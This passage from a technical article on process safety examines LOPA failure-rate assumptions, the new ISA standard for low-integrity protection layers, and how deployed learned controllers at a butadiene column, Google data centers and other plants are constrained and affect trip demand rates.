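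People can change the BPCS more easily than the SIS. According to Marszal, in another Kenexis episode, plants can generally change a control loop without the formal procedure for managing changes, and an operator can switch a loop to manual at any time. Suppose the gas vessel's override keeps interrupting production, and a frustrated engineer raises its setting from 8.5 to 9.1 bar during a night shift. The override now acts after the trip, so it no longer prevents any demands on the SIS, and it has much less time to prevent a rupture if the SIS fails. The risk analysis would still list the override with a factor of 10 until somebody compared the document with the configuration.

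### Is 0.1 failures a year too pessimistic?

Marszal reports that somebody objects to the 0.1 figure in every LOPA meeting, and he thinks the objection is largely right. At that rate, a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten dangerous loop failures a year, and most plants have far fewer. He suggests that the figure may be closer to a 90% or 99% confidence limit than to an average.

Assuming that a control loop fails more often than it does can waste money and create other risks. If the gas vessel's loop fails only once in 100 years, the SIS needs a risk reduction factor of 100 instead of 1,000, and the company would be paying for a better valve, extra sensors or more frequent tests that it doesn't need. Bridges and colleagues add that unnecessary SIFs cause spurious shutdowns, and that the restarts bring their own risk of accidents.

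Marszal replies that anyone who claims a lower failure rate is claiming a control loop of at least SIL 1 quality, and should design, test and maintain it accordingly. He also points out that the average loop failure rate is based on hardware statistics, which exclude cases where an engineer changes a setting without review or an operator leaves the loop in manual. The figure of 0.1 also comes from a company-wide table, and people use it without examining the particular loop's service, design or components.

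A plant's own experience is weaker evidence of loop reliability than it appears. Bridges and colleagues describe sites that believe their loops are unusually reliable after 20 years of operation. These sites may overlook failures of some loop components, or leave out faults that someone corrected before they caused trouble. Twenty years is also a short record for a single loop. Even with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3 / 20 = 0.15 a year, which is too high to confirm the standard's figure. Supporting a rate of 0.1 a year would take 30 years without a failure, and supporting 0.01 would take 300.

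Pooling the records of similar loops gives stronger evidence. If 100 comparable loops had 20 dangerous failures in total over 20 years, the average would be 0.01 failures per loop per year. That would be a good reason to believe the objection, provided the plant had also counted the failures its operators caught in time. Even with good data, however, clause 8.2.2 would not let the plant use the lower figure unless it built and managed the loop to IEC 61511.

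Another objection is that adding up the frequencies of an event's many causes can give an unrealistic total (*Applicability of LOPA Summation on Scenarios with Multiple Bpcs Failure*, 2024). If twelve control loops could each cause the same event 0.1 times a year, the sum is 1.2 a year, which exceeds the limit of one demand a year for low-demand operation. Because the pessimism in each figure adds up, an analyst may design for a demand rate that operators have never seen. A more detailed analysis of the individual loops would be worthwhile in such cases.

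The ordinary formula can also overestimate how often an event happens. Bridges and colleagues consider a layer that fails 1 time in 100, faces ten demands a year and is tested once a year. The formula gives 10 × 0.01 = 0.1 events a year. But the event cannot happen more often than the layer fails, which is about 2 × 0.01 / 1 year = 0.02 times a year. They recommend using this failure rate instead of the cause's frequency when demands are more than twice as frequent as tests.

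These figures are too imprecise to justify a long argument over a factor of two. Bridges and colleagues estimate that any value in a LOPA is uncertain by a factor of 10 in either direction. The errors may not cancel out, because the same managers and maintenance staff look after every layer, and a badly run plant will have more failures in all of them.

They go further and call calculated frequencies below 10⁻⁴ a year meaningless. Their evidence comes from the nuclear industry, where licensing studies estimated the risk of a core meltdown at one in a million per reactor-year. They count eight meltdowns in about 9,000 reactor-years, three of them unpublished. Counting only the five published meltdowns, the rate is one in 1,800 reactor-years, more than 500 times the predicted rate. There is little reason to think that risk estimates for chemical plants are better, although the plants may differ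 from reactors.

The gas vessel's target of 10⁻⁵ a year is well within the range that Bridges and colleagues distrust. They advise using LOPA to compare alternatives rather than trusting its absolute results. That comparison is still useful here because, whatever the true frequency of a rupture, an analysis that relies on one well-separated BPCS layer and a strong SIS has fewer ways to be badly wrong than one that relies on three BPCS layers and a weak SIS.

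### How a control limit could earn a factor of 10

The 2003 guidance gives an example of a BPCS layer that is independent of its cause. The cause is a failed flow loop, and the protection is a pressure loop with its own transmitter, its own controller and its own valve, which vents gas to the flare. Engineers could redesign the gas vessel's override along these lines:

| Requirement | What the override would need |
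|---|---|
| Independence from the cause | Its own pressure transmitter, input card, processor, output card and valve |
| Ability to prevent the event | A vent valve to the flare, large enough to stop the pressure rising with the feed valve fully open |
| Speed | At the fastest rise of 0.02 bar a second, 50 seconds from 8.5 bar to the safe operating limit, or 25 seconds if it is also to avoid a trip |
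| Availability | Automatic mode whenever the vessel contains pressure, with a record of every bypass |
| Security and change control | A setting that operators cannot alter, and a formal review before anyone else does |
| Testing | Regular tests of the whole function, from transmitter to valve |

Even a claimed risk reduction factor of 10 depends on testing. If the override develops a hidden dangerous fault once in 20 years, a yearly test keeps its average probability of failure at about 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. This is below the required limit of 0.1, although the analyst may still claim only a factor of 10. If nobody tests the override for ten years, the same approximation gives 0.25, and the factor falls to 4.

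Until recently, no dedicated consensus standard covered this sort of upkeep for protections below SIL 1. ISA has now published ANSI/ISA-84.91.03-2025, on "low integrity protection layers". According to Processing Magazine's *ISA-84.91.03*, it came out in late 2025 and compliance is voluntary. It covers instrumented protections that have a claimed risk reduction factor of no more than 10 and do not follow the rules for a SIS. The standard's scope statement equates these with what IEC 61511 calls BPCS protection layers. According to SIS-TECH's *A New Standard*, a course description from the company of committee co-chair Angela Summers, the new term avoids confusion because people often take "BPCS" to mean the control system itself.

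The new standard doesn't increase the credit for control limits. The rules for classifying a layer and claiming risk reduction remain in clauses 8 and 9 of IEC 61511, and alarm management and cybersecurity have their own standards. ISA adds requirements for keeping a layer working throughout its life, including its specification, design, testing, maintenance and documentation. Processing Magazine also mentions change control and bypass management. Plants that already treat most of their protections as part of the SIS may notice little difference, but those that rely on interlocks in the control system may find gaps.

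Plants may have less freedom than "voluntary" suggests. SIS-TECH describes the standard as enforceable under process safety management regulations, and the American rule does require employers to document that their equipment follows recognized good engineering practice. Kevin Klein of Chevron, another co-chair, expects the standard to matter most after accidents, when investigators ask which standards existed and whether the company did something equivalent. Summers says she has worked on cases where the failure was in an interlock or other instrumented function outside the SIS that people had bypassed or managed poorly.

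Summers recommends starting with an honest inventory of the functions a plant relies on. For the gas vessel, that inventory would include the redesigned override. The clamp on the pressure target would not count as protection against a failed control loop, however well the plant maintained it, because it cannot stop the pressure rise that such a failure causes.

The clamp could earn credit against a different cause, such as an operator entering a target of 9.8 bar by mistake. The control system has not failed in that case, and the clamp stops the error. To claim a factor of 10, the plant would have to prevent operators from changing the clamp, review any change to it, and test it regularly by entering a target that is too high. The plant probably could not also claim credit for the alarm, because the shift that made the mistake would have to respond to it.

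## What deployed learned controllers disclose about their limits

A few companies have used learned controllers to run real equipment and described how they limited the controllers. Nearly all of these accounts come from the firms that built, sold or bought the controllers. The most detailed account concerns a controller that Yokogawa, a maker of control systems, supplied for a distillation column at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The plant belonged to JSR until April 2022 and now belongs to ENEOS Materials.

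### The butadiene column

The column uses heat to separate butadiene, a flammable hydrocarbon used in synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Waste heat costs almost nothing, but its supply is unstable, and a sudden change in the weather can upset the column. Koul (2022) reports in *AI driven solution for chemical plants is highly safe and efficacious* that relying on waste heat risked poor quality, while using ordinary heat meant losing the savings. Conventional control could not manage this trade-off, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes.

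Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026) gives the fullest description of the project. It reports a talk by Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, at Yokogawa's conference, and Yokogawa sponsored the coverage. Earlier statements agree with it on the main steps, but they come from the same two companies. Yokogawa also cites two research papers on the algorithm, but both are about a different process, vinyl acetate production.

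The team first trained the controller on a plant simulator in only about 30 learning trials. Engineers then compared the controller's choices with past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong (Yokogawa, 2022). They repeated the comparison with live data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with the controller's instructions. If its behaviour was hard to explain or the energy saving was unclear, the team trained the controller again.

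For the next six months, the controller only made recommendations. Operators reviewed them and typed the valve settings they accepted into the control system. Sakura credits this period with reducing the risk and building trust. But it was a weaker test of the controller's limits, because only moves that an operator had approved reached the column.

The controller then ran the valves directly for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced in March 2023 that the plant had formally adopted the controller. Over about a year, the controller had handled outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C and had used 40% less steam than manual control. Sakura says it has now been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems.

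That record covers at least two versions of the controller, so "four years" does not mean four years' experience with one fixed policy. In 2023 the companies reported that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant. But Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022 and another that plant staff were already building. Both accounts can be true if the old model would have worked but the team replaced it anyway.

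### What limited the controller

Sakura says that rule-based limits constrained the controller, that the control system's existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and that operators could switch the controller off. Its principle was that the model was "never the only safety barrier". No published account gives a value for any of these limits.

FDMA, Japan's fire and disaster management agency, hosts a set of worked examples for the national guideline on AI reliability in plants. The JSR example, which predates the 35-day run, adds a little more detail. Engineers restrict the controller's output to a range that corresponds to the equipment's "allowable safety operating specifications". A separate mechanism, such as monitoring with rule-based indicators, can overwrite the output, and independent interlocks and alarms provide further protection. However, the same generic diagram appears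 in other companies' examples, so it may describe the guideline's template more than JSR's plant. The heads of the project at JSR and Yokogawa also already knew the guideline, since both had sat on the committee that wrote it.

This controller sets the valves directly, whereas most learned controllers that Bloor and colleagues would recommend set targets for ordinary control loops. A limit on the valve settings does not limit the level in the column, just as the gas vessel's clamp does not limit the vessel's pressure. Neither company says whether the rules also covered the level.

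The one published figure for the level comes from the plant's staff, who say the model operates within plus or minus 5% of the target level and that they would like to reach 2%. They do not say whether the 5% is an enforced limit or a measure of how well the controller performs. The margin between the level and the alarms also cannot be calculated without the alarm limits. If the target were 50% of the sensor's range, the level would stay between 45% and 55%. A high alarm at 80% would be 25 points above that band, and one at 60% would be 5 points above it. With the 5% starting deadband that Siemens reproduces for level alarms, the alarm at 60% would clear only when the level fell back to 55%, the top of the band.

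Tighter control would not necessarily widen that gap. If the level varied by only 2 points, the plant could keep the target at 50% and gain 3 points of margin, or raise it to 53% and gain none. Yokogawa describes the second choice as a benefit of conventional advanced control, where smaller deviations let a plant run closer to its limits.

Yokogawa's 2022 statement defines an interlock as a mechanism that prevents start-up until certain conditions are met, so such an interlock does nothing once the column is running. The same statement says that the control system works together with emergency shutoff devices, and plant staff mention safety instrumentation, so the column very probably has trips as well. Their settings and the number of times they have acted are not public.

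Yokogawa built the controller, while JSR was responsible for judging its safety and considering what safety systems it needed. This division makes sense because JSR, as the plant's owner, knows the hazards. Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* adds that in Yokogawa's method, the plant's technical team checks the model's connections to the safety and alarm functions. But neither company says who chose the limits, or whether anyone recalculated the alarm and trip settings for the valve positions the controller could command.

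### Switching the controller off

Staff say they can stop the controller if it misbehaves and return to normal operation of the control system. For these two valves, that used to mean an operator making an adjustment every 15 minutes. After four years of automatic control, some operators on a shift may never have done this for a full day. METI, the Japanese ministry that subsidized the project, reports that managers at the power company Kansai Electric similarly feared that automating routine work would erode the skills they relied on in accidents.

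Yokogawa's Hiroaki Kanokogi, one of the algorithm's inventors, told reporters in 2022 that people were still very important for recovering from unexpected disturbances. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), Kanokogi also said that staff must still monitor the process from the control room, as with conventional control. The fallback therefore depends on staff who monitor the controller but rarely have to intervene.

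During the 35-day trial, operators phoned a member of the production team several times to ask whether they could stop the controller, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. They left it running and the trial succeeded, but it is a little troubling that they felt they had to ask. These calls are the nearest thing to a near-miss report in any of the public accounts. It would be useful to know how close the level was to its alarm when the operators called, since they may have been worried by an unfamiliar move that was perfectly safe.

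### A refinery trial with a warning for unfamiliar conditions

FDMA's examples include a second controller, from the refiner ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks, whose output goes straight to the plant. It uses supervised learning, in which a program learns from historical data to predict the results of different settings. The companies required its output to stay within the range of allowable safe operation so that it would not exceed the equipment's design limits.

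They also required it to signal when the plant was outside the conditions it had trained on. Such a signal could catch untested combinations like the corrosive corner in the cooler example. The signal can be wrong, so the requirement limits false assurances to below "a certain level", which it does not specify. Conditions seen in training can still damage the plant, so the signal would supplement a corrosion limit, not replace it.

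Another requirement was to bring the number of control-system alarms caused by disturbances as close to zero as possible. This is the only case here where a company made alarms an explicit measure of a learned controller's performance. The alarm count would be a good measure only if the alarm settings stayed fixed. These are all design requirements, and FDMA gives no operating results to compare with them.

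### Google's data center cooling

Google disclosed more about what happens at a limit in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018). Its cooling system reads thousands of sensors every five minutes. Neural networks predict how possible actions would affect temperatures and energy use, and the system selects the actions that save the most energy within its constraints.

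Data center operators defined those constraints. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence and checks the remaining choice against the operators' list. It sends the instructions from the cloud to the data center, where the local control system checks them against its own constraints. If the system still violates a constraint, control passes automatically and smoothly to a neutral state. Operators can also take over at any time, and the cooling then runs on its ordinary rules.

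The second check protects against a corrupted instruction or an error in the cloud software, but it would not help if operators had entered the same wrong temperature limit in both places. In layer of protection analysis, both checks are also control functions, and the earlier rules on shared parts would apply to them.

Google deliberately kept the controller within a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed, even though this reduced the energy savings. This is the clearest public example of such a trade-off. Savings compared with historical performance still grew from 12% at launch to about 30% after nine months. Google planned to widen the range as the technology matured, but Gamble and Gao do not say how wide it was or what evidence would justify widening it.

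A hydrocarbon plant can copy this structure, but it has less reason to expect the same safety record. If cooling fails in a data center, servers overheat and may shut down, which is expensive but does not release a flammable liquid. The automatic transfer happens after a violation, which a data center can probably tolerate if it is brief. Google also had working rules to fall back on, whereas the butadiene column had two valves that conventional control had never managed.

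### Gas treatment and water treatment

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several coordinated controllers were running at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. They use the same algorithm as the butadiene column's controller and control the removal of acid gases, including toxic hydrogen sulfide. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that engineers trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the existing control system so that the plant's safety functions would apply. Neither company has said which variables it limited.

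Initial results included 10–15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity. Amine is the liquid that absorbs the acid gases. If the saving means that less amine circulates while the amount of acid gas stays the same, each litre carries 11–18% more acid gas, and heavily loaded amine is more corrosive to steel. The plant may have had ample margin for the higher loading, but a corrosion engineer should check such a change against the integrity operating windows (IOWs). None of the companies' statements about these controllers mentions IOWs.

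Yokogawa has been more specific about RT-OP, an optimizer that sends targets to the existing advanced control system at a liquefied gas plant. RT-OP relies on a detailed model of the process and may not count as a learned controller. Yokogawa says RT-OP's high and low limits always stay synchronized with those of the control system below it. Synchronization prevents outdated copies but, like the clamp tied to the gas vessel's alarm, it also passes on any limit that someone widens without a review.

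For water treatment, the available description is of a product from RLCore, a company that develops reinforcement learning for this and other industrial uses. According to RLCore's *Safety Guardrails*, engineers can set a permitted range for each target, a maximum change per step and limits on process variables. The system can send alarms to operators, who have a button to turn it off. The document names no plant and gives no values.

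The maximum change per step is useful, and no other company mentions one. It would help keep a controller within the fatigue limits on heat exchangers, although it would not count the cycles.

At a water plant, a controller that adds too little disinfectant could make many people ill without causing any unusual pressure or temperature, and some contamination shows up only in laboratory tests. A shutdown can also cause harm, because people need the water. Good results at a water plant would be weak evidence of how a controller would perform on a column full of butadiene, where a dangerous event can develop within minutes.

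### The disclosures side by side

| Controller | What the limits covered | Who set them | What happens at a limit | Published distance to alarms or trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, butadiene column | Valve settings; possibly the level, within 5% of target | Not stated; JSR judged the safety | Not stated; operators can stop the controller | None |
| ENEOS Corporation and Preferred Networks, refinery trial | Operating settings | Not stated | Separate logic can correct the output | None |
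| Google, data center cooling | Cooling actions and conditions, not itemized | Data center operators, with a second set in the local system | Checks before each action; transfer to a neutral state after a violation | None |
| Aramco, acid gas removal | Not stated | Not stated | Existing safety functions apply | None |
| RLCore, product description | Targets, change per step, process variables | Not stated | Alarms to operators, who can switch it off | None |

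### Performance is public, but margins are not

Together, these accounts are decent evidence that learned controllers can save energy and run for long periods. The butadiene column is the strongest case, because its owner has kept using the controller long after the publicity of the first trial. The owner would probably have gone back to manual control if the controller had caused frequent trouble.

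The same accounts give almost no information about the size of the safety margin. Two columns could each run for 35 days without a takeover or any off-specification product and have very different margins. The level in one might never come within 20 points of an alarm, while the controller in the other might reach its clamp 50 times a day and set off an alarm every week that operators acknowledge and ignore. Both owners could truthfully publish the same press release. The phrase "without model-related problems" is also vague, since a trip that began with a stuck valve might not count as model-related even if the controller had been running too close to the trip setting.

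Companies have understandable reasons to keep trip settings private, including security and commercial secrecy, but they could still publish margins as proportions. The gas vessel normally runs at 7 bar, its controller stops at 7.5 and its trip is at 9, so the controller may use 25% of the distance between normal operation and the trip. Publishing that percentage would not reveal any of the pressures. The owner could also publish how many hours a year the controller spends at its clamp, and how many alarms and trips occurred in the years before and after the controller went into service. Most plants should already have the data, because control systems log their alarms and IEC 61511 requires owners to track demands on the safety system.

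## How a learned controller changes the risk calculation

An analyst who includes a learned controller in a layer of protection analysis (LOPA) has to estimate how often it could start an accident. None of the deployed controllers in the previous section comes with such an estimate. The gas vessel's analysis has so far assumed an ordinary pressure loop that fails dangerously once in ten years. A learned controller could fail in ways that such a loop cannot. Even when working as intended, it could hold the pressure closer to the trip setting, so that ordinary disturbances reach that setting more often.

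The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), a reprint of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, covers this situation in an example scheme that sorts uses of AI by their effect on safety functions. Level D covers AI that has no effect on safety functions because engineers have segregated it and controlled its behaviour well enough. Level C covers AI that is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, for example by raising or lowering the demand rate on a safety system.

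The vessel's learned controller belongs in level C even if it has no connection to the safety instrumented system (SIS), because its actions help determine how often the pressure reaches 9.0 bar. The scheme allows level C systems to learn only during development, whereas level D systems may also learn in service. A controller that kept learning in service would therefore not fit the scheme.

### Failures that can start an accident

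LOPA requires a frequency for each initiating event and a list of the protections that would still work. In the examples below, the learned controller moves the gas vessel's feed valve directly, just as the butadiene column's controller moves the column's valves.

| Failure | Example | What determines the frequency | What else it may disable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The controller accepts a wrong measurement | The pressure reading freezes at 6.9 bar and the controller keeps opening the valve | Undetected faults in any sensor that can mislead it | Alarms and overrides that use the same sensor |
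| Conditions are unlike the training data | The feed gas has a composition that is not in the plant's records | How often such conditions occur, and how often the response is dangerous | Protections that the same conditions affect |
| Drift | The plant fits a larger feed valve, but the controller uses the old openings | Changes to the plant, and the time since the last check | Limits calculated for the old valve |
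| A faulty update | A retrained version responds to rising pressure by opening the valve | The number of updates, and the share of bad ones that pass the tests | Clamps that engineers load with the same tools |
| Several targets move together | The controller raises the feed and the heating at once | Usually one of the failures above | Other control loops, and possibly the trip |

An ordinary pressure loop depends on one sensor, but a learned controller may read dozens. If a fault in either of two sensors could make the controller act dangerously, and each sensor fails unnoticed once in 50 years, together they contribute 0.04 initiating events a year. A sensor can also cause trouble without failing. The Bureau of Indian Standards gives the example of a replacement sensor whose different bias makes the readings in service differ from those used in training.

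Unfamiliar conditions are a particular problem for controllers trained only on plant records. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, explain how this happens. During training, the program estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a when the process is in state s. It repeatedly adjusts each estimate towards:

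r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and γ is a factor that gives later rewards less weight. The maximum covers every next action a′, including those that operators never took in that state. The records contain no data to correct the estimates for untried actions, and the maximum selects whichever one the program overestimates most.

For instance, suppose ten untried valve openings are each worth 100 points, and the program's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will average about 115, so the controller learns to prefer a move for a benefit that does not exist. Newer training methods reduce the problem by avoiding untried actions or valuing them cautiously, but Durkin and colleagues warn that controllers trained this way may act unsafely in conditions with few records.

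Such a fault is systematic: it recurs whenever the same conditions do. If unfamiliar conditions arise once a year and the controller responds dangerously 1 time in 10, dangerous responses occur 0.1 times a year on average. The analyst should also check what else those conditions affect, because a cold snap outside the training data could also freeze the line to an alarm's pressure sensor.

Drift can be harder to notice. After a plant gets a larger feed valve, the same valve opening lets in more gas, but pressures and flows may at first look familiar, so a check for unusual inputs may find nothing wrong. The risk lasts until someone tests the controller against the changed plant, so a constant yearly rate is only an approximation. If there are two relevant changes a year and each has a 1 in 50 chance of causing a dangerous upset, they add 0.04 expected upsets a year.

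Four updates a year, each with the same chance, add 0.08. Rudy Belliardi, secretary of the IEC committee for industrial control, points out in *IEC TC 65 Industrial-process measurement, control and automation* (2026) that repairs may also be updates. Belliardi warns that engineers may have to retrain a model because they cannot patch one component, and may be unable to reproduce the incident that led to the repair. Retraining can change behaviour that had already passed its tests.

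These four invented rates add up to 0.26 a year, compared with 0.1 for the ordinary loop. With the company's target of one rupture in 100,000 years and one independent layer in the basic process control system (BPCS), the SIS would need a risk reduction factor of 2,600 instead of 1,000. If the learned controller only chose the setpoint for an ordinary pressure loop, the analyst would have to add that loop's failure rate to the total.

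A more reliable SIS may not be enough when several targets move together. The vessel's trip setting of 9.0 bar is based on the pressure rising by no more than 0.02 bar a second and the response taking 20 seconds. If the controller turned up a heater while the feed valve was fully open and the outlet was blocked, the pressure might rise by 0.03 bar a second. It would then reach 9.6 bar before it stopped rising, above the safe operating limit of 9.5 bar, even if every part of the trip worked. The analyst could not count the trip as protection for this scenario until engineers lowered its setting, shortened its response or prevented the combination.

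An attacker could deliberately cause any of these failures at a chosen time, so a frequency based on random faults is of little use for estimating that risk. According to Kenexis, the 2016 edition of IEC 61511 added a separate security risk assessment of the SIS for this kind of threat. The assessment should include the route updates take to the learned controller if any part of that route also leads to the SIS.

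### Why the rate cannot go below the floor

A confident supplier could choose smaller numbers and arrive at 0.02 failures a year. The analyst could not use that figure, because it is below the IEC 61511 floor of roughly 0.1 a year for an ordinary BPCS. If the plant's evidence suggests 0.26 a year, the analyst should use that figure rather than the floor.

An ordinary loop can go below the floor if its owner builds and manages it to safety integrity level (SIL) 1. Most learned controllers do not have that option yet. The Bureau of Indian Standards divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for class I. Class II needs additional methods, and no adequate methods were known for class III in 2024. The software libraries that run a neural network may be class I, but the trained network is more likely to be class II or III.

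BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* gives the scope of a draft of IEC 61508, the general safety standard. Under the draft, the standard applies to class II software only together with a new specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which was still unfinished in May 2026. The draft does not extend the standard to class III software, although the concept of a safety integrity level can apply to the hardware that runs it. A reliable processor will still execute a bad policy, so hardware failure rates cannot justify a lower figure for the controller as a whole.

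Belliardi also urges caution because AI systems are probabilistic and can produce different outputs from the same inputs. This is true of many language models, but a trained control policy can be deterministic. The bigger difficulty with such a policy is that nobody can test every combination of inputs. If a controller reads 20 sensors and each reading is sorted into only ten ranges, there are 10²⁰ possible combinations, and the controller's output may also depend on earlier readings.

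IEC 61511 requires a clear and traceable record of whatever rate the team adopts. Ed Marszal of Kenexis says a later reader should be able to tell whether a figure came from a company standard, an outside study or the team's own discussion. For a learned controller, the team should also record which version the figure applies to.

### What operating experience can prove

The limit used earlier for ordinary loops, 3 divided by the years without a failure, also applies to a learned controller, but only under certain assumptions. If dangerous failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ a year, the probability of none in T years is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

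e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / T ≈ 3 / T

| Time without a dangerous failure | 95% upper bound (failures a year) |
|---|---|
| 35 days | 31 |
| 1 year | 3 |
| 4 years | 0.75 |
| 30 years | 0.1 |

The true rate may be much lower than the bound. A controller that fails once every ten years on average has a 67% chance of running for four years without a failure, and one that fails every two years still has a 14% chance. Four years without a failure therefore make a very bad controller unlikely, but they are weak evidence for distinguishing a good controller from one that fails five times as often. A single dangerous failure would increase the time needed to support a rate of 0.1 per year from 30 years to about 47.

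The butadiene column's record of just over four years would give a bound of about 0.75 a year if every assumption held, but that record covers at least two versions of the controller.

The most demanding assumption is that the controller stays the same. If engineers retrain it every three months, no version has a longer record than that, and the bound never falls below 12 failures a year. They could argue that a small update preserves most of the evidence, but they would have to show that the new version behaves like the old one under the conditions that matter.

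The plant must also stay the same, including its feeds, its equipment and the controller's operating range. Only the hours when the controller was in charge count. As with ordinary loops, the record must include failures that people or trips stopped in time. If a supplier counts only accidents, its record mixes the quality of the controller with that of the protections around it.

Records from learned controllers are harder to pool than records from ordinary loops. Thirty identical controllers running for a year would in principle give the same bound as one running for 30 years, but policies trained for different columns are unlikely to be identical. Identical policies would also share every systematic fault, and a fault that appears only in severe cold could go undetected in all 30 if the winter were mild.

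A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than the plant covers 30 years of operation in 11 days. The Bureau of Indian Standards recommends simulation for tests that would be dangerous or too expensive in reality, and engineers can use it to inject sensor faults and combinations of faults. But simulation is better for finding failures than for proving that they are rare, because a simulated run without failures proves a low failure rate only for the disturbances in the simulator, and only if the simulator reproduces them correctly.

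The standards accept some evidence from service. According to *IEC 61508-7 ED3*, an entry in Genorma's online catalogue of standards, the next edition of IEC 61508-7 revises its annex on equipment "proven in use". The Bureau of Indian Standards also recommends using an AI system's incident statistics as continuing evidence of its safety, but describes such statistical arguments as relatively new for AI.

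### What a clamp outside the model is worth

A clamp outside the policy can stop a bad command whatever the policy has learned. The Bureau of Indian Standards calls this arrangement a safety cage and warns that tight limits can make the learned controller behave like the limiter, which removes the benefit of using a learned controller. A fixed limit on the controller's output can also be too loose, because the process does not respond instantly. By the time pressure, for example, reaches its limit, it may be rising too fast to stop.

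A limit that accounts for how fast the pressure is changing avoids this. If the pressure is rising by 0.02 bar a second and takes 20 seconds to stop rising, it will rise another 0.4 bar. A limiter that has to keep it from exceeding 8.5 bar must act at 8.1 bar, but it can act closer to 8.5 bar when the pressure is rising more slowly. Control engineers use a mathematical version of this idea, the barrier function, to find the states from which a process can still remain within its limits.

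The credit a limiter can be given depends mainly on what it shares with the learned controller. In the table, the shared clamp reads the controller's pressure sensor and reduces the opening of the same feed valve. The separate limiter has its own sensor, logic and vent valve.

| Cause of rising pressure | Shared clamp | Separate limiter |
|---|---|---|
| The policy opens the valve too far | Works | Works |
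| The pressure sensor reads low | Fails | Works |
| The feed valve sticks open | Fails | Works if the vent is large enough |
| A faulty update also changes the clamp | Fails | Works if engineers load its program separately |

The invented failure rates illustrate the difference. Suppose 0.02 of the 0.26 failures a year come from the pressure sensor that the clamp shares. If the clamp stops nine out of ten of the remaining failures, 0.044 a year get past it, a reduction by a factor of about 6. If faulty updates also disable the clamp, 0.116 a year get past it and the factor is only 2.2. A separate limiter that stops nine out of ten failures of every kind lets through 0.026 a year, a factor of 10.

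The shared clamp is worth installing, since even a factor of 2.2 more than halves the number of upsets that reach the next protection. But an analyst should not credit it against the learned controller's failures as a group. An analyst could reasonably argue for credit against unfamiliar conditions alone, when the sensor and valve are healthy, if the clamp ran on a different processor and nobody could change it without review. That credit would use up the one BPCS layer the analyst may count when the BPCS caused the event.

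The separate limiter could claim a factor of 10 on the same conditions as the redesigned override described earlier.

Some developers propose a safeguard that is itself learned. Durkin and colleagues, at Imperial College London and Shell, train one neural network to propose actions and a second to assign a penalty to each possible action. The second network then adjusts the proposed action to lower its penalty. On a simulated polymer reactor, the combination remained stable during start-up and two kinds of product change, and it could outperform conventional control. The second network may well improve the controller, but if both networks learn from records that lack a dangerous condition, both can be wrong when it occurs, so the second should not count as an independent protection layer.

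Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs have a similar weakness. The Bureau of Indian Standards says that simple limits on each input are unlikely to find gaps in the training data when there are many inputs. Networks that output a confidence score can assign high confidence to wrong answers.

### More demands without any failure

The separate limiter protects against failures, but a controller can increase risk when nothing has failed. With a safety instrumented function (SIF) that fails 1 time in 100, the LOPA formula gives:

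| Demands a year | Hazardous events a year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| 1 | 0.01 | 100 years |

In the gas vessel, running half a bar higher could make this difference. Suppose disturbances that raise the pressure by at least 2 bar despite the operators' response occur once in ten years, and disturbances of at least 1.5 bar occur once a year. With the vessel at 7.0 bar, a disturbance must be at least 2 bar to reach the trip. At 7.5 bar, the top of the controller's envelope, 1.5 bar is enough. The demand rate rises tenfold to once a year, the upper limit for low-demand operation. To restore the original risk, the plant would need a SIF that fails only 1 time in 1,000.

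Raising the operating pressure makes existing causes more likely to end in a demand but adds no new cause, so a LOPA that lists only equipment failures and human errors can miss the change. The analyst should therefore recalculate the frequencies of those causes for the pressure at which the controller will run.

A learned controller could also reduce demands on the safety trip. If the pressure averages 7.0 bar and swings by up to 0.5 bar, it peaks at 7.5 bar. A controller that limits the swings to 0.2 bar could raise the average to 7.2 bar and still lower the peak to 7.4 bar, which increases both production and the margin below the trip setting. Automation also removes some human errors. Operators who adjust a column every 15 minutes make about 35,000 adjustments a year, and any of them could be a mistake.

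This argument works for disturbances that the controller can damp. It is much weaker for a blocked outlet or a stuck valve, where the pressure keeps rising whatever the controller does, and starting at a higher pressure leaves less time before it reaches the trip setting. Which effect is larger depends on what usually causes demands on the safety trip at the plant.

Emerson recommends tracking how often and for how long a process runs near its safety limits, along with alarms, bypasses and demands on SIFs. It prefers live readings because stored data is often compressed and can lose short peaks. Emerson gives no measured relationship between time near a limit and SIF demands, so each plant would have to establish its own from its own data.

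A fair comparison needs similar feeds, production rates and seasons, with the alarm and trip settings unchanged. It takes three years without a trip demand to rule out a rate of one a year with 95% confidence. Alarms are more frequent, so they reveal a change sooner. A rise from 12 to 30 alarms in otherwise similar years would be hard to explain by chance and would justify moving the controller away from the limit before a trip occurred. The plant should also check the bypass records, because demands can go uncounted while a trip is bypassed.

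### The joint guidance of December 2025

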